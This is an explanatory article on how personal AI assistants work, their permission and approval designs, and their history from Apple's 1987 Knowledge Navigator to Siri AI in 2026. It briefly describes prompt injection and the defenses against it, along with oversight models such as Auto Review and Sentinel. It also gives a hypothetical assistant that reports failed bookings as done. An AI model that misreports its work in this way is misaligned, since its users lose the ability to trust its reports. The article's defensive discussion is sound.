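# Personal AI assistants: why they arrived later than promised and what limits their reliability

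## What a personal AI assistant is and how it works

A personal AI assistant is software that acts for one person across email, calendar, shopping, travel and messages. Technology companies have promised such software since the 1980s. Products that carry out varied errands for millions of people appeared only in autumn 2026, and it is still unclear how far users should rely on them.

A personal AI assistant is defined by the trust its user places in it. It acts in the user's name, with the user's accounts, on tasks the user has only partly specified. If the user says "move my dentist appointment to next week", a chatbot will explain how to reschedule and perhaps draft a message, but the user has to do the rest. A command system, such as the Siri that Apple put on the iPhone in 2011, matches the request to one of a fixed set of functions. If one of them is moving a calendar entry, it will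 move the entry but leave the appointment with the dentist unchanged. A full assistant has to reschedule the appointment itself, which means dealing with the dental practice and committing the user to a time. It also has to settle details the user never mentioned, such as whether another dentist at the practice will do, or whether a late-change fee is acceptable.

People also call the older command systems personal assistants, and a chatbot app may now have an assistant inside it. The distinction still matters because the test for a chatbot is the quality of its text, while the test for an assistant is whether it completed the task, such as moving an appointment. *From Chatbot to Digital Colleague* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the research, describes a shift from generating better answers to turning a user's intent into completed work.

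Some of the new products also start work without a fresh request. In one example from OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, a television drops $300 in price a few weeks after the user bought it. The assistant notices, checks the store's price-match policy, and starts a refund request once the user approves.

Most of the products available in December 2026 are only months old. Meta's Muse opened to US phone users on September 8 (Schenck, 2026, *Meta tackles agentic AI with the launch of Muse*) and had reached the UK by late November (Levytam, 2026, *Meta Brings Its Muse AI Agent to the UK*). OpenAI launched Dots, the assistant inside ChatGPT, on September 29. On December 2 it extended Dots from the $100-a-month plan to the $20 plan and to Europe (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*). Apple released Siri AI on September 14 (Qureshi, 2026, *Siri AI is Now Available*),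 with a waitlist at launch and a minimum requirement of an iPhone 15 Pro (MacRumors, 2026, *Reminder*). In mid-October, *The AI Assistant Wars* (Siegler, 2026) listed Google's Gemini Spark as still in beta and Microsoft's Copilot app as newly released with a feature called Autopilot. Amazon has Alexa+, a language-model version of its voice assistant. Startups make Instinct and Town. OpenClaw, an open-source project that drew a burst of enthusiasm earlier in the year, had reached version 2.0 by September.

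### One errand, step by step

The new products share a design called an agent, in which a language model runs in a loop, choosing actions, carrying them out through software and reading the results. The model takes in text and images and produces only text, so it cannot open a calendar on its own. An ordinary program around the model, called the harness, supplies everything else, including tools, memory, permissions and the loop.

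The harness first assembles a text containing standing instructions, the user's request and a description of each available tool, and sends it to the model. The model's reply may contain a tool call, which is a structured request to run a function. The harness runs the function, adds the result to the text and sends all of it back to the model. Each round is called a step, and the whole sequence of steps on one task is called a run. The run ends when the model replies with a message to the user instead of another tool call.

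Suppose the user types the dentist request on Monday, December 7, and the appointment is on Thursday at 10:00.

**Reading the request.** The harness supplies today's date and the time zone, because the model has no clock. The model then has to interpret "next week", which should mean December 14 to 18. If the user had typed the same words on Sunday the 6th, they could have meant the week beginning the next morning or the one after it. A misreading triggers no error message, so the assistant can carry out every later step correctly for the wrong week.

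To look up a dentist appointment, the model produces a call such as `find_events(query="dentist", from="2026-12-07", to="2026-12-11")`. The harness checks that the function exists and that the user has connected a calendar, then runs the search and returns the results. If the call has the wrong format or the calendar service times out, a well-built harness reports the error so that the model can try again. An empty result is harder to handle. If the entry reads "Dr. Osei, 10:00", a search for "dentist" finds nothing, and the model may tell the user that no appointment exists. It may also invent a time, which would be a hallucination, a false statement that a model presents as fact. The remedy is grounding, which here means taking the time only from the calendar entry.

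**Choosing a slot.** The harness fetches next week's calendar entries and the model compares the gaps. Some gaps may not be free time, because the user may not have entered the school run or the forty minutes it takes to cross town. The practice's free hours are also unknown at this point, so the sensible output is a short list of times to ask for.

**Contacting the practice.** This is the first step outside the user's own accounts, and probably the hardest. If the practice's booking system has a connector for the assistant, one tool call may be enough. A small practice may well have none, so the assistant must use the website as a person would. The harness sends the model a screenshot, the model replies with a place to click or text to type, and the harness performs that action in a browser and sends a new screenshot. In principle, this works on any site that people can use, but it takes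 many more steps than a tool call, and a web page gives no structured report of success or failure. If a cookie banner appears at the wrong moment, a click meant for "Confirm" can land on the banner instead.

Signing in is another obstacle. Ortiz (2026) reported in *Dots opens up* that Dots can now log in to websites through ChatGPT's own password manager or 1Password. Some checks, however, are meant to establish that a human is present. xAI's manual for its assistant Grok Bot, *Approvals, security, and privacy*, explains that for a CAPTCHA or a passkey, the Bot hands its cloud computer over to the user, who completes the step and tells the Bot to continue.

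The other route is email. The model drafts a message and the harness sends it. A reply may take hours, and the model does not run in the meantime, so the harness has to restart the loop when the reply arrives. OpenAI, for example, offers tasks that run when a new Gmail message arrives.

**Confirming.** The practice writes back that it could offer Wednesday the 16th at 8:30, with a $40 charge for the late change. The user still has to agree to the time and the fee, and the practice still has to agree to the booking. The model has to keep these two agreements separate and summarize the offer correctly, and the harness has to pause the run until the user answers. The typical mistake is to treat "we could offer" as a completed booking. Delay can also cause problems. According to xAI, an approval request triggered by an incoming message in Grok Bot expires after 30 minutes, so a user in a long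 meeting may come out to find that the Bot has done nothing and someone else has taken the 8:30 slot.

To record the new appointment, the model calls a function to change the calendar entry, and the harness writes the change. If the model creates a new entry and leaves the old one, the user has two appointments. The closing message, "Done, you're booked for Wednesday at 8:30", is generated text like the rest of the model's output, and it can be false, for instance if the booking form never went through. A well-designed harness has the model read the calendar back and look for the practice's confirmation before reporting success.

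According to Zhang and colleagues, early agents failed because of wrongly formatted actions, missing observations, failed tool calls and intermediate errors they didn't recover from. Any one of these could spoil a whole run. Small error rates at each step also add up over a long task.

The loop is expensive too. Each step runs the model again on a longer text, so a thirty-step errand costs many times as much as a single chat answer. OpenAI's head of consumer ChatGPT described Dots to *Fortune* in November as "compute-heavy", and Forlini connects the move to the $20 plan with cheaper models. By OpenAI's figures, GPT-6.2 Sol costs about one-seventh as much on harder everyday tasks as GPT-6 Astra, the model behind Dots at launch.

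### Memory, permissions and approval

The model retains nothing from one step to the next, so the harness has to send it all the information it needs to choose the next action. The maximum length of this input is called the context window. Emails, web pages and screenshots fill it quickly. When it is nearly full, the harness has to drop or summarize the older parts, which can remove an instruction that the user gave at the start.

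The harness gets around this with stored memory. It keeps notes in files or a database outside the model and copies those that look relevant into the context window. When an assistant "remembers" that its user prefers mornings, the harness has retrieved a line of text saying so. The note may be out of date, or the search may miss it. Sharing the notes across channels helps. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) describe a texting feature for Dots that draws on the same memory as the app, so a user can start the dentist errand at a desk and answer a question about it from the bus. Zhang and colleagues count reliance on the context window among the main bottlenecks of current systems, and favor a persistent workspace with files and logs that outlast the run. In the dentist case, a file could record that the practice has been slow to answer and which times the assistant has already proposed,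 so that a run resuming four hours later would start from the right place.

Permissions determine what an assistant is able to do. An instruction such as "Don't email anyone without asking me" is a sentence in the context window, and it works only as long as the model follows it. But if the user has connected the mailbox for reading only, the harness has no function for sending, so the model cannot send an email whatever it outputs. Passwords can be protected in a similar way. xAI states that in Grok Bot, the harness fills saved logins into web pages without showing them to the model, which therefore cannot leak them. Payment cards have weaker protection, because in chats in the Grok Bot app, the Bot can see a saved card's number and security code in order to type them at checkout.

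The companies also isolate the environments in which their assistants work. Schenck reported that Muse runs in a private virtual machine, and each dot has its own computer, according to OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026). Grok Bots are less isolated, because all of one user's Bots share a single cloud computer, with its files and open browser sessions. xAI tells users not to treat separate Bots as a security boundary.

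A confirmation step covers actions that are neither impossible for the agent nor freely allowed. The agent must stop and get the user's approval before taking them. Grok Bot has the most fully documented version. Before each action, an automatic check called Auto Review either lets it run or shows the user a card with the proposed operation and its inputs. The user can allow it once, deny it, or choose "Always allow", which saves a rule so that similar actions run without approval in future. Users can also write their own rules in plain words, up to 20 that allow actions and 20 that require asking. If two rules conflict, Grok Bot asks. It does not treat text from an email or a web page as the user's request. This is a defense against prompt injection, in which an agent mistakes outside text for an instruction from its user.

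Auto Review is itself a language model, and xAI says it should complement tight permissions and explicit approval boundaries, not replace them. Other companies have similar designs. A separate agent, Sentinel, checks that Muse does nothing online that the user has not approved, and OpenAI runs a separate check before dots act. A second model may well catch the first one's errors, but it can also make its own, and the companies describe these checks without saying how often they miss something.

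Assistants could ask for approval more often, but people tire of it. The to-do app Todoist has a help entry for users who ask whether they can turn off ChatGPT's request for approval before every change. Users can set how often ChatGPT asks. One help entry is weak evidence, but the problem is plausible, because an assistant that asks six times about a dentist appointment saves the user no effort. Each product therefore asks at some points and not at others, and products differ even in how they handle payments. US subscribers approve a dot's purchases through ChatGPT Wallet, according to *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide* (Keverenge, 2026). Grok Bot fills in a saved card at checkout without asking for separate approval each time, and xAI advises anyone who wants to approve every payment not to save the card.

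### Capability and reliability

Whether an assistant works depends on both its capability and its reliability. Capability is how often it succeeds on average, while reliability covers how consistently and predictably it behaves, how well it handles small changes in conditions, and how bad its failures are.

Suppose two equally capable assistants each try to move 100 dentist appointments and succeed with 90. The first fails at the ten practices that take bookings only by phone, and tells the user each time. The user can hand over every appointment and make the ten calls. The second fails at ten practices with no visible pattern, and reports all ten as done. The user has to check all 100 appointments or sometimes turn up on the wrong day. Checking an appointment takes about as long as moving it, so supervising the second assistant uses up most of the time it was supposed to save.

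A demonstration can show that an assistant is capable of a task, but it is almost no evidence of reliability. Testing reliability requires running the same task many times or changing something small, such as the layout of the booking page. This partly explains why assistants have disappointed people for so long. Siegler wrote in *Can Someone Finally Architect Personal Assistant AI?* on September 1 that earlier assistants could manage a demo or two but broke almost everywhere else.

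An assistant needs to be more reliable for some tasks than for others. A missed discount costs a few dollars, while a wrong flight can cost hundreds and a deleted mailbox may be impossible to recover. Siegler could imagine people letting agents handle their email but doubted that they would let agents book a trip. xAI's manual similarly recommends starting with read-only tasks and drafts, and requiring approval for sending, purchasing and deletion. It adds that an approval does not reverse work the Bot has already completed.

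## Early promises: from Apple's Knowledge Navigator to Facebook M, 1987 to 2018

In 1987 Apple's chief executive, John Sculley, ended a keynote at Educom, a computer trade show for universities, with a five-minute film about the future of computing. It shows a professor at home with a talking software agent and a tablet computer called the Knowledge Navigator. Most later promises of a personal assistant resemble it. Siegler puts the film first in a list of disappointments that also includes Microsoft's Bob, Clippy and Cortana.

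### The Knowledge Navigator film

In Apple's 1987 concept video *Knowledge Navigator*, a professor comes home and opens a tablet the size of a large book. A butler in a bow tie appears on the screen and lists the calls that are waiting. The professor ignores most of them, his mother's among them, and asks for material for a talk on deforestation in the Amazon, including an article he remembers from about five years earlier. The butler finds it and gives the date as 2006, which sets the story in about 2011. The butler then interrupts to say that a colleague is calling, and the two scholars talk by video, swap data and build a simulation together. The butler is named Phil and also manages the calendar, as Willison noted in *Apple's Knowledge Navigator concept video (1987)* (2024).

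Sculley did not expect any of this soon. In his autobiography, *Odyssey*, published the same year, he wrote that a future Macintosh, due "early in the twenty-first century", might be "a wonderful fantasy machine".

Phil, the assistant in Apple's 1987 Knowledge Navigator video, understands speech, finds and combines documents, handles calls and appointments, and judges what matters to its owner. Real products gained these abilities at very different times.

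| | Siri, 2011 | ChatGPT at launch, 2022 | Assistants in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding speech | A limited set of spoken commands | Almost any request, but typed | Almost any request, spoken or typed |
| Finding and combining documents | Web searches, with no combining | Summaries of text the user pasted in, with no live search | Searches and summaries, with some invented facts |
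| Handling calls and appointments | Calls and calendar entries on command | Nothing, for lack of access to accounts | Calendar changes, messages and some outside bookings |
| Judging what matters to its owner | Nothing | Only what the user explained in the chat | Some unprompted work, of uncertain quality |

Phil's judgment is easy to miss in the film because it appears only in a well-timed interruption of the professor's work for the colleague's call. The 2026 assistants try something similar, such as when a dot detects a price drop and proposes a refund request. The hard part is choosing the right moments. A program that interrupts for everything will never miss an important call, but its owner will soon switch it off. Phil could not choose wrongly because the scriptwriter, Doris Mitsch, decided both who would call and whether the professor would want to talk.

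In *Making Knowledge Navigator* (2024), the film's creative director, Hugh Dubberly, matches its technologies to the products that realized them. He dates the touch interface to the iPhone in 2007 and the tablet to the iPad in 2010, both in good time for Sculley's forecast. For intelligent agents he gives Siri in 2011 and ChatGPT in 2022. Those dates are generous, since neither product could have done Phil's job. The agent came about fifteen years after the date in the story.

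The team that made Apple's Knowledge Navigator film didn't need to know how hard it would be to build the agent it showed. According to Dubberly Design Office (2007), they had six weeks and about $60,000. The tablet was a wooden model, and they produced its screens on a video paint box. They added the talking agent to carry the story, because viewers would not have understood what the professor was doing if he had only pointed silently at a screen. They also assumed that everyone would recognize a conversing computer as science fiction. But Apple made half a dozen sequels, and Hewlett-Packard, Sun and AT&T made films of their own. Alan Kay, a computer scientist then at Apple, thought the main question the film raised was whether people would want to use technology this way, not whether the technology was probable.

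### Delegation or direct control

Researchers took up Kay's question in the 1990s. Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Lab wanted software agents that learn a user's habits and act on them. Ben Shneiderman of the University of Maryland wanted software that users can predict and control directly.

In her 1995 article *Intelligent Software*, Maes observed that a growing number of untrained people had to use computers. Ordinary software did nothing until its user gave a detailed command, and she thought that this "will have to give way to some form of delegation". She compared three kinds of agent using the example of an executive who wants every email about a meeting to go to an assistant named George. The executive can write a rule that forwards any message containing the word "meeting", but such an agent is only as good as its owner's programming. Engineers can instead give the program facts from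 which to infer what to do (executives have assistants, this one's is George, assistants need to know the schedule). Researchers had been trying this for 40 years without producing a commercial agent, because they could not write down all the common sense it would need. Maes preferred a program that monitors how the executive handles email, detects that messages about meetings always go to George, and offers to forward the next one.

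In a 1995 *Wired* interview, preserved in Elon University's collection of predictions, Maes guessed that her group's agent-based mail system would become a product "in the next two years".

Shneiderman and Maes debated in public twice in 1997, and *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (Shneiderman and Maes, 1997) contains excerpts. Shneiderman had coined the term "direct manipulation" in 1982 for software in which the user points at visible objects, sees the effect within a tenth of a second and can reverse it. His example was FilmFinder, which displayed 1,500 films as dots arranged by year and popularity. Users could move a slider to remove films that were too long and click on a dot to see the cast.

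Shneiderman's best argument was that people will take responsibility for what a system does only if they can predict what it will do. In cockpits and nuclear control rooms, he said, operators who are unsure how the automation will behave switch it off, and in an emergency they may lose help they badly need. A smaller example came out of the debate itself. Maes had suggested that Shneiderman's autofocus camera was a kind of agent. A colleague taking pictures with it didn't know that it focused only on a narrow area in the center, and almost all the photographs came out blurred. Shneiderman was not sure whom to blame, since he had given no instructions, the colleague had pressed the button, and the manufacturer had built a camera that gave too little feedback.

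Maes answered that people do not want to do some tasks at all. Even with a perfect interface for repairing a car engine, she would take the car to a mechanic. She would give up control over the details as long as the job got done reasonably well and saved her time. Kasbah, one of her group's systems, applied this kind of delegation to trading secondhand goods. A student could tell an agent to sell a U2 album for $12, to go no lower than $9, and to hold out on price until the end of a two-month period. The agent then bargained with other people's agents. The group had tested Kasbah with 200 people and was preparing a trial for 15,000 at MIT.

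A member of the audience asked how this would apply to medical systems and cockpits. Maes replied that she had chosen problems where mistakes do little harm, because she believed it would be very hard to make agents that are always right. If an agent recommends a dull web page, the user loses a few seconds. Such problems exclude much of what people want from an assistant. Kasbah's price floor capped the loss at a few dollars, but there is no such natural limit on the harm an agent can do when it books flights or writes to an employer.

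By the end, Maes and Shneiderman held similar views. Maes described agents as a complement to direct manipulation and said that users must be able to bypass them. Shneiderman accepted learning algorithms "below the table" as long as what the user saw stayed predictable. He also complained that the organizers of a conference on autonomous agents had refused to include the supervision of agents as a topic. Eric Horvitz later proposed combining the two approaches, using a scheduling program called Lookout as an example. The approval cards in the 2026 products are a similar compromise.

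### Facebook M

In August 2015, Facebook announced M, an assistant inside the Messenger chat app. It was open to a small test group in California and took on far more than Siri did. BuzzFeed News' *Facebook Is Shutting Down M, Its AI Concierge* reported that M had reserved restaurants, booked plane tickets, argued with cable companies and sent parrots to a rival news organization. Facebook employees used it to order piñatas for birthday parties.

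People did much of Facebook M's work. Software drafted a reply to each request, and a contractor either sent the draft or, if it didn't make sense, wrote a new one. Big Medium's *Facebook’s Perfect, Impossible Chatbot*, which summarizes a 2017 article from *MIT Technology Review*, describes the human takeover as invisible to the user, but Quartz's *Facebook contractors are helping train a computer to do their jobs* mentions "tell-tale delays" before some of the better answers.

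Facebook never published the share of requests that needed a person. Cory Weinberg of The Information reported that people did most of the work, and that claim is well supported. A more exact figure, over 70%, has circulated since M closed, but it is not well supported and may instead describe the failure rate of Messenger's chatbots in aggregate. MediaPost's *Facebook Chatbots Hit 70% Failure Rate* used it that way when Facebook was encouraging outside developers to build those chatbots.

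Early staffing figures show how expensive M would have been to expand. A Facebook spokesperson told Business Insider (*Facebook's new virtual assistant can do wonders*) that the company had "a few dozen" trainers, its term for the people behind M. They served a few hundred users, while Messenger had 700 million. If 30 trainers served 300 users, the same ratio would require 70 million trainers for all of Messenger. A large service would have used its staff much more efficiently, but even one trainer per thousand users would require 700,000 people. For comparison, BuzzFeed News reported in 2018 that Facebook had 3,500 content moderators and was adding 4,000.

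Facebook planned for the trainers to teach the software to replace them. "Everything the trainers do, we record every step," said Alex Lebrun, whose startup Facebook had bought. In November 2015 the head of Messenger, David Marcus, thought the company had "a good chance" of extending M to everyone. Facebook's AI researchers first estimated that M would need tens of thousands of requests before it could book a restaurant without help. An unnamed person who knew the planning told Weinberg that the estimate later grew to many millions. Only that person's account supports the figure, but it fits what M's leader, Laurent Landowski, told *MIT Technology Review* in April 2017. He said the team sometimes put the goal three or five years away, "but maybe it's 10 years or more", and assistants that could run varied errands for millions of people arrived nine and a half years later.

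On January 8, 2018, Facebook announced that M would close on January 19. The company told CNNMoney that it had wanted to learn "what people needed and expected of an assistant" (*Facebook to shut down M, its personal assistant*, 2018). A spokesperson declined to tell The Register why M was closing, how many people had worked on it or what it had cost (*Facebook gives its 007s license to kill M*, 2018). The usual explanation, that human labor was too expensive and the software could not take over, is therefore an inference, though a strong one.

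M helps separate the problem of automation, which Facebook had not solved, from problems of interface and demand that usually accompany it. The interface worked, and users typed requests in ordinary words into a chat window, much as they do with assistants in 2026. The requests kept coming, and contractors answered them around the clock for more than two years. This is limited evidence of demand, because many people would enjoy a free human concierge, and it does not show how many would have paid for one. Still, people already understood what an assistant was for.

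### Why a demonstration misleads

An assistant that books a table at one restaurant may do so by a method that wouldn't work at another. People who see it succeed tend to assume it can book other restaurants too, because a person who can book one can almost certainly use the same general skills to book another.

Even a simple restaurant booking comes in many versions. The party may be two people or nine, and one guest may need a table they can reach without steps. The restaurant may take reservations online, by phone or not at all, it may require a deposit, and it may be full at the requested hour. If ten such details can each take three forms, there are 3^10, or 59,049, versions of the booking. With fourteen details, there are 3^14, or almost 4.8 million. A program doesn't have to train on every version, since what it learns about deposits for two people should also hold for nine. But the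 less it can carry over from one case to another, the more examples it needs. This may be partly why Facebook's estimate rose from tens of thousands of requests to millions.

In a demonstration, the presenter chooses the one version of a task that the audience sees. Apple's Knowledge Navigator film was the extreme case, because it followed a script and had no working program behind it. Facebook M's testers chose their own requests and could have found the software's limits within minutes, but contractors handled every variation that the software could not.

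In April 2017 Facebook gave all its American Messenger users a version of M that ran without the contractors. Opus Research's *The New M* (2017) lists its six functions: suggesting stickers, making payments, sharing a location, coordinating plans, starting a poll and hailing a ride. Each function follows nearly the same steps every time, so a demonstration of this version would have given a fair idea of the product.

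## Siri and Alexa: replacing command systems with language models

Siri descends from a military research project. In 2003 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, hired SRI International, a nonprofit laboratory in California, to lead CALO (Cognitive Assistant that Learns and Organizes). Over five years, about 300 researchers at some 25 institutions worked on software that would handle an office worker's email, meetings and documents and improve by observing its user, much as Pattie Maes had proposed in the 1990s. In 2007 SRI spun off a company to make a consumer version, which was released as an iPhone app called Siri in February 2010. Apple bought the company that April and released Siri on the iPhone 4S in October 2011, while it was still in beta (Scientific American, *iPhone 4S Assistant Siri Does Her Beta Best*).

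An early demonstration of Siri included the request "I'd like a romantic place for Italian food near my office". According to Pixel Envy's *Siri Takes on Siri, Now Old Enough to Drive*, Apple's older Siri always had trouble with the words "near my office". The version Apple previewed in June 2026 handled them without error.

### How a command system handles a request

The older versions of Siri and Alexa were both what engineers call intent-and-slot systems. An intent is a type of request that the system has a function for, and a slot is a detail the function needs. In the request "Set a timer for twelve minutes", the intent is to set a timer, and the slot is the duration, twelve minutes.

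1. Speech recognition turns the recording into text.
2. A classifier scores the text against every intent on the list. "Set timer" might score 0.97 and "set alarm" 0.02. If no intent scores high enough, the system apologizes or offers a web search.
3. Another program looks for words that fill the intent's slots. A timer needs a duration, so the program picks out "twelve minutes" and converts it to 720 seconds. If the user gave no duration, the system has a stock question ready: "For how long?"
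4. The system calls the timer function with the number 720 and reads out a reply from a template.

The early steps can go wrong, and most people who have used Siri have probably had it set a timer for fifty minutes when they asked for fifteen. But once the number reaches the timer function, ordinary code sets the timer the same way every time. Engineers can list everything the system can do and test each item. The programs are also small enough to run on a watch.

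Suppose the user says "Set a timer for as long as my sister's pasta recipe says", and the recipe is in a text message from Tuesday. The classifier still picks the timer, but the slot program finds no duration, so Siri asks how long to set it for. The cooking time is on the phone, but no function on the list opens a message, finds the recipe and returns the time. Apple could write one, but it wouldn't help a user whose recipe is in a photo. Facebook M's trainers faced the same variety of requests, but they could improvise.

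Command systems also handled follow-up requests poorly. If a user asks about some alarms and then says "turn those on as well", the second request doesn't name the alarms, and the system leaves that slot empty unless an engineer has foreseen that exact sequence. Nikola Mrkšić, a former Siri researcher, told Tom's Guide that Siri lost track of follow-ups because Apple had built it for a different era of AI (*Why Siri never worked like ChatGPT*). Christoffel (2026), in *Here are 100+ things Siri AI can do on your iPhone*, recalled using the old Siri for reminders, timers, music and messages in the car, and learning not to rely on it for much else.

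### Apple's 2024 promise and the delay

At its developer conference in June 2024, Apple promised a Siri that would draw on the user's messages, emails and calendar, understand what was on the screen, and act inside apps. One of its examples was the question "Siri, when is my mom's flight landing?"

A person with access to the phone could find Mom's arrival time in a minute. The software has to work out who "Mom" is, find the message with her flight details, extract the flight number and look up the current arrival time. *Siri's Growing Pains* (Seitz, 2025) points out how much can go wrong in this process. A family may have more than one person called Mom, and the inbox may hold several flights, some of them changed or canceled. If the software picks the wrong person or flight, the arrival time it gives will look just as plausible, and the user may leave Mom waiting at the airport.

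Apple began advertising the new Siri with the iPhone 16 in September 2024. It announced a delay on March 7, 2025, and then withdrew the ads, according to MacRumors' *Apple to Pay $250 Million to Settle Class Action Over Delayed Siri* (2026).

Robby Walker, who ran Siri, told Apple's staff that the company had delayed the features over quality and that they worked properly only two-thirds to 80% of the time, according to Bloomberg's account, which Seitz quotes. Such figures rarely become public for unreleased products, but this one is only a rough guide because Apple has not published which requests it tested or how it defined success. Apple could presumably have filmed an excellent demonstration with software that worked this often, but even at 80%, someone who makes five such requests a day can expect about one failure a day.

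In August 2025 Bloomberg reported a more technical explanation from Craig Federighi, Apple's head of software. Apple had first tried a hybrid that kept the old system for commands such as setting timers and used a language model for everything else. The combination did not work well enough, so Apple rebuilt Siri around a single new design.

A hybrid is appealing because it keeps the timers working, but requests that need both systems probably cause trouble. Setting the pasta timer, for example, is a command that also requires a search of the user's messages. Some program has to recognize this, send the search to the language model, and pass a duration back to the timer. If it sends the whole request to the command system instead, the assistant will ask "For how long?" again.

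### The legal claims

Critics doubted that the features existed in June 2024. The blog Daring Fireball, quoted by Seitz, called Apple's presentation a concept video because Apple had shown no one the features working live. That would make it similar to the Knowledge Navigator film, except that Apple was about to use it to sell phones. Nover, in *Apple faces false advertising lawsuit over AI promises*, cites a Bloomberg report that the technology was a "barely working prototype" when the promotion began that fall.

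Peter Landsheft, an iPhone buyer, sued Apple in March 2025 on behalf of US customers, arguing that they had overpaid for phones whose advertised features were missing. According to the Washington Examiner's *Apple reaches $250 million settlement with customers over AI capabilities*, the Better Business Bureau's National Advertising Division also criticized Apple's advertising, finding that the phrase "available now" gave the impression that the new Siri would be ready at launch. Apple replied that its marketing accurately described a phased rollout and that nearly two dozen other AI features were already available.

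Apple settled for $250 million without admitting wrongdoing. The terms became public in May 2026, and a judge gave preliminary approval in July, with a final hearing due on February 24, 2027, as Lake reported in *What is the Apple Siri settlement?* (2026). About 37 million phones qualify. Owners who claim by December 21 will get $25 to $95 per phone if few of them file, and possibly less if very many do. The owners' lawyers expect payments of at least $61.06, the amount their experts think each buyer overpaid.

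No court has ruled on whether Apple misled anyone, and The Next Web noted that the settlement leaves other claims over Siri open. Shareholder Eric Tucker, for example, sued in June 2025 over the effect of Apple's statements on its stock price, according to MacTech (2026).

### Siri AI and App Intents

On June 8, 2026, Apple (2026) announced the rebuilt assistant under the name Siri AI. It came out with iOS 27 on September 14, again as a beta, and worked only in English until Apple added more languages on October 26. Apple said in June that the initial release would exclude China, as well as iPhones and iPads in the European Union.

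Siri AI's language models run partly on the device and partly on Apple's servers. Apple used Google's Gemini models to train them, according to Engadget's *iOS 27 with Siri AI will be available on September 14* (2026). The harness, which Apple calls the system orchestrator, connects the models to an index of the user's content and to a collection of actions in apps. The server models are expensive to run. 9to5Mac reported that Apple limits use of some features that depend on them and gives more access to subscribers on most of its paid storage plans.

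In *I spent 48 hours comparing Siri AI to Gemini*, Bhutani (2026) asked a developer preview of Siri AI to find a restaurant that an acquaintance had recommended by text message, check whether it would be open, and write an email proposing lunch there. Siri AI found the restaurant's name in the phone's index and the opening hours on the web, then produced a draft ready to send. After five minutes of back-and-forth, Gemini had found neither the message nor a backup invitation that Bhutani had sent by email. This was one reviewer's test of a preview, but the errand is close to what Apple had promised two years earlier.

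Siri AI acts inside apps through a framework called App Intents. For each action that Siri may use, the developer declares a name, the information the action needs and the type of each piece. A to-do app might declare `AddTask(title: text, due: date, list: task list)`. When the user says "remind me to pay Ana back on Friday", the language model chooses this action and fills in the title and the date, and the app's code adds the task.

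As the name suggests, much of the old design survives, including intents, slots and the fixed function at the end. The language model has replaced the classifier and the slot program, so it can handle phrasing that no engineer foresaw and take a missing value from an email or a message. It still cannot use a function that nobody has written. In the dentist errand, Siri AI could presumably move the calendar entry and draft an email to the practice, but it could fill in the practice's booking form only if someone had declared that as an action. Assistants that operate websites through screenshots don't have this restriction.

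Coverage is patchy because it depends on thousands of separate companies. Gadget Hacks predicted in June that Apple's own apps would almost certainly adopt the framework in full and that many outside developers would not be ready in time. It also noted that Apple groups its ready-made templates for actions by category, such as mail, messages and photos, so a request that fits no category is less likely to work. The work may not be in some companies' interest. An app that earns money from advertising loses ad views when its users stop looking at the screen, and some retailers refuse to deal with outside agents.

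Reading an app's content is a separate problem from acting in it. Siri AI can search a third-party app only if the developer has connected it to Spotlight, Apple's search index. In a mail app without that connection, Siri AI will miss a delivery notice that it would have found in Apple Mail. A user who doesn't know about Spotlight won't know why Siri AI finds some delivery notices and misses others.

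But app coverage can also work in Apple's favor. In *Siri AI beats Gemini at the thing that matters most*, Singh (2026) compared the two assistants in India in October. Siri AI added and managed tasks in the to-do app TickTick without Singh having to name the app each time, and it put groceries in the cart at Blinkit, a delivery service. When Singh asked Gemini to add a task to TickTick, it put the task in Google Tasks without checking first. Singh credits Apple's staff in India, who worked with local developers, and Apple's practice of using the App Store to promote apps that meet its requirements. Gemini has more partners in North America, including Instacart and Zillow, so an American reviewer might well have reached the opposite verdict. Both results would reflect the companies' agreements with developers more than their language models.

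### What worked and what failed in autumn 2026

Reviewers liked Siri AI best for finding things. In Podfeet's *Siri Successes and Failures* (2026), the author asked Siri AI, while recording a video, about any past donation to an app called Blip. Within a second or two, it found a thank-you email from July 2025 and a completed reminder to donate. Persaud (2026), in *4 Of The Biggest Problems I Have With Siri AI*, opened a vacation booking and asked how to get to the resort from the airport. Siri AI found a friend's message in a group chat saying the transfer was free. The old Siri could not have handled either request. According to Christoffel, the journalist David Pogue tried 125 requests and was impressed.

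Siri also got better at handling follow-up requests. In a July test, Techlicious asked Siri AI to turn on a 7:30 alarm and then asked what other alarms were set around that time. Siri AI listed those at 7:33 and 7:36 and correctly interpreted "turn those on as well".

The complaints are more surprising, because many concern things the old Siri did well. Davep (2026), who mostly used Siri to set timers and reminders by speaking to a watch, reported in *Siri is broken* that these requests had been almost instant. After the update they took about 20 seconds when they worked at all, and more often they failed, sometimes with a message that the main device was unavailable. This suggests that the watch now depends on the phone for work it used to do alone, and Apple does require a compatible iPhone nearby for Siri AI on a watch. Stinson (2026), in *Some iPhone Owners Say Siri AI Is Far From Intelligent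 Now*, reported trouble with lists and smart home commands. The Podfeet post described Siri AI as "very hit or miss" on long walks, when it has to take requests by voice.

A language model offers little benefit for setting a twelve-minute timer. The old system already handled the request, and the new one adds a larger program that can be slow, unavailable or wrong. Apple seems to recognize this, at least as a temporary problem, because it lets users switch back to the old version, now called Siri Classic. *4 Disadvantages Of Using The New Siri (And How To Switch Back)* (Stinson and Wirth, 2026) explains how. Switching back restores the old timers but removes the new version's search through old emails.

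Some of the faults have little to do with language models. Persaud found that Siri AI sometimes went silent after a request, and that the iPhone often answered requests meant for the watch. The watch problem is older than Siri AI, and Gemini handled it better on Google's devices. Persaud still ranked Gemini ahead overall in November, while Bhutani and Singh preferred Siri AI because they gave most weight to personal information and actions in apps. Viticci (2026), in *iOS and iPadOS 27*, writes that Siri AI's underlying models are worse than the competition's, but that no competitor can match its access to the phone's apps and personal data.

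All of this evidence comes from individual users, and none of it gives a failure rate. People are also more likely to write a blog post about a timer that fails than one that works. Apple has not published a newer figure than Walker's.

iOS 27.3 should make Siri AI better at coordinating actions across several apps, according to a Bloomberg report that InternetUA's *Siri AI відстає від конкурентів* (2026) summarizes. Apple is also developing an agent, but Chawake warned in *Apple's AI agent may arrive too late as rivals race ahead* (2026) that the company's slow release cycle could leave it behind.

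### Alexa+

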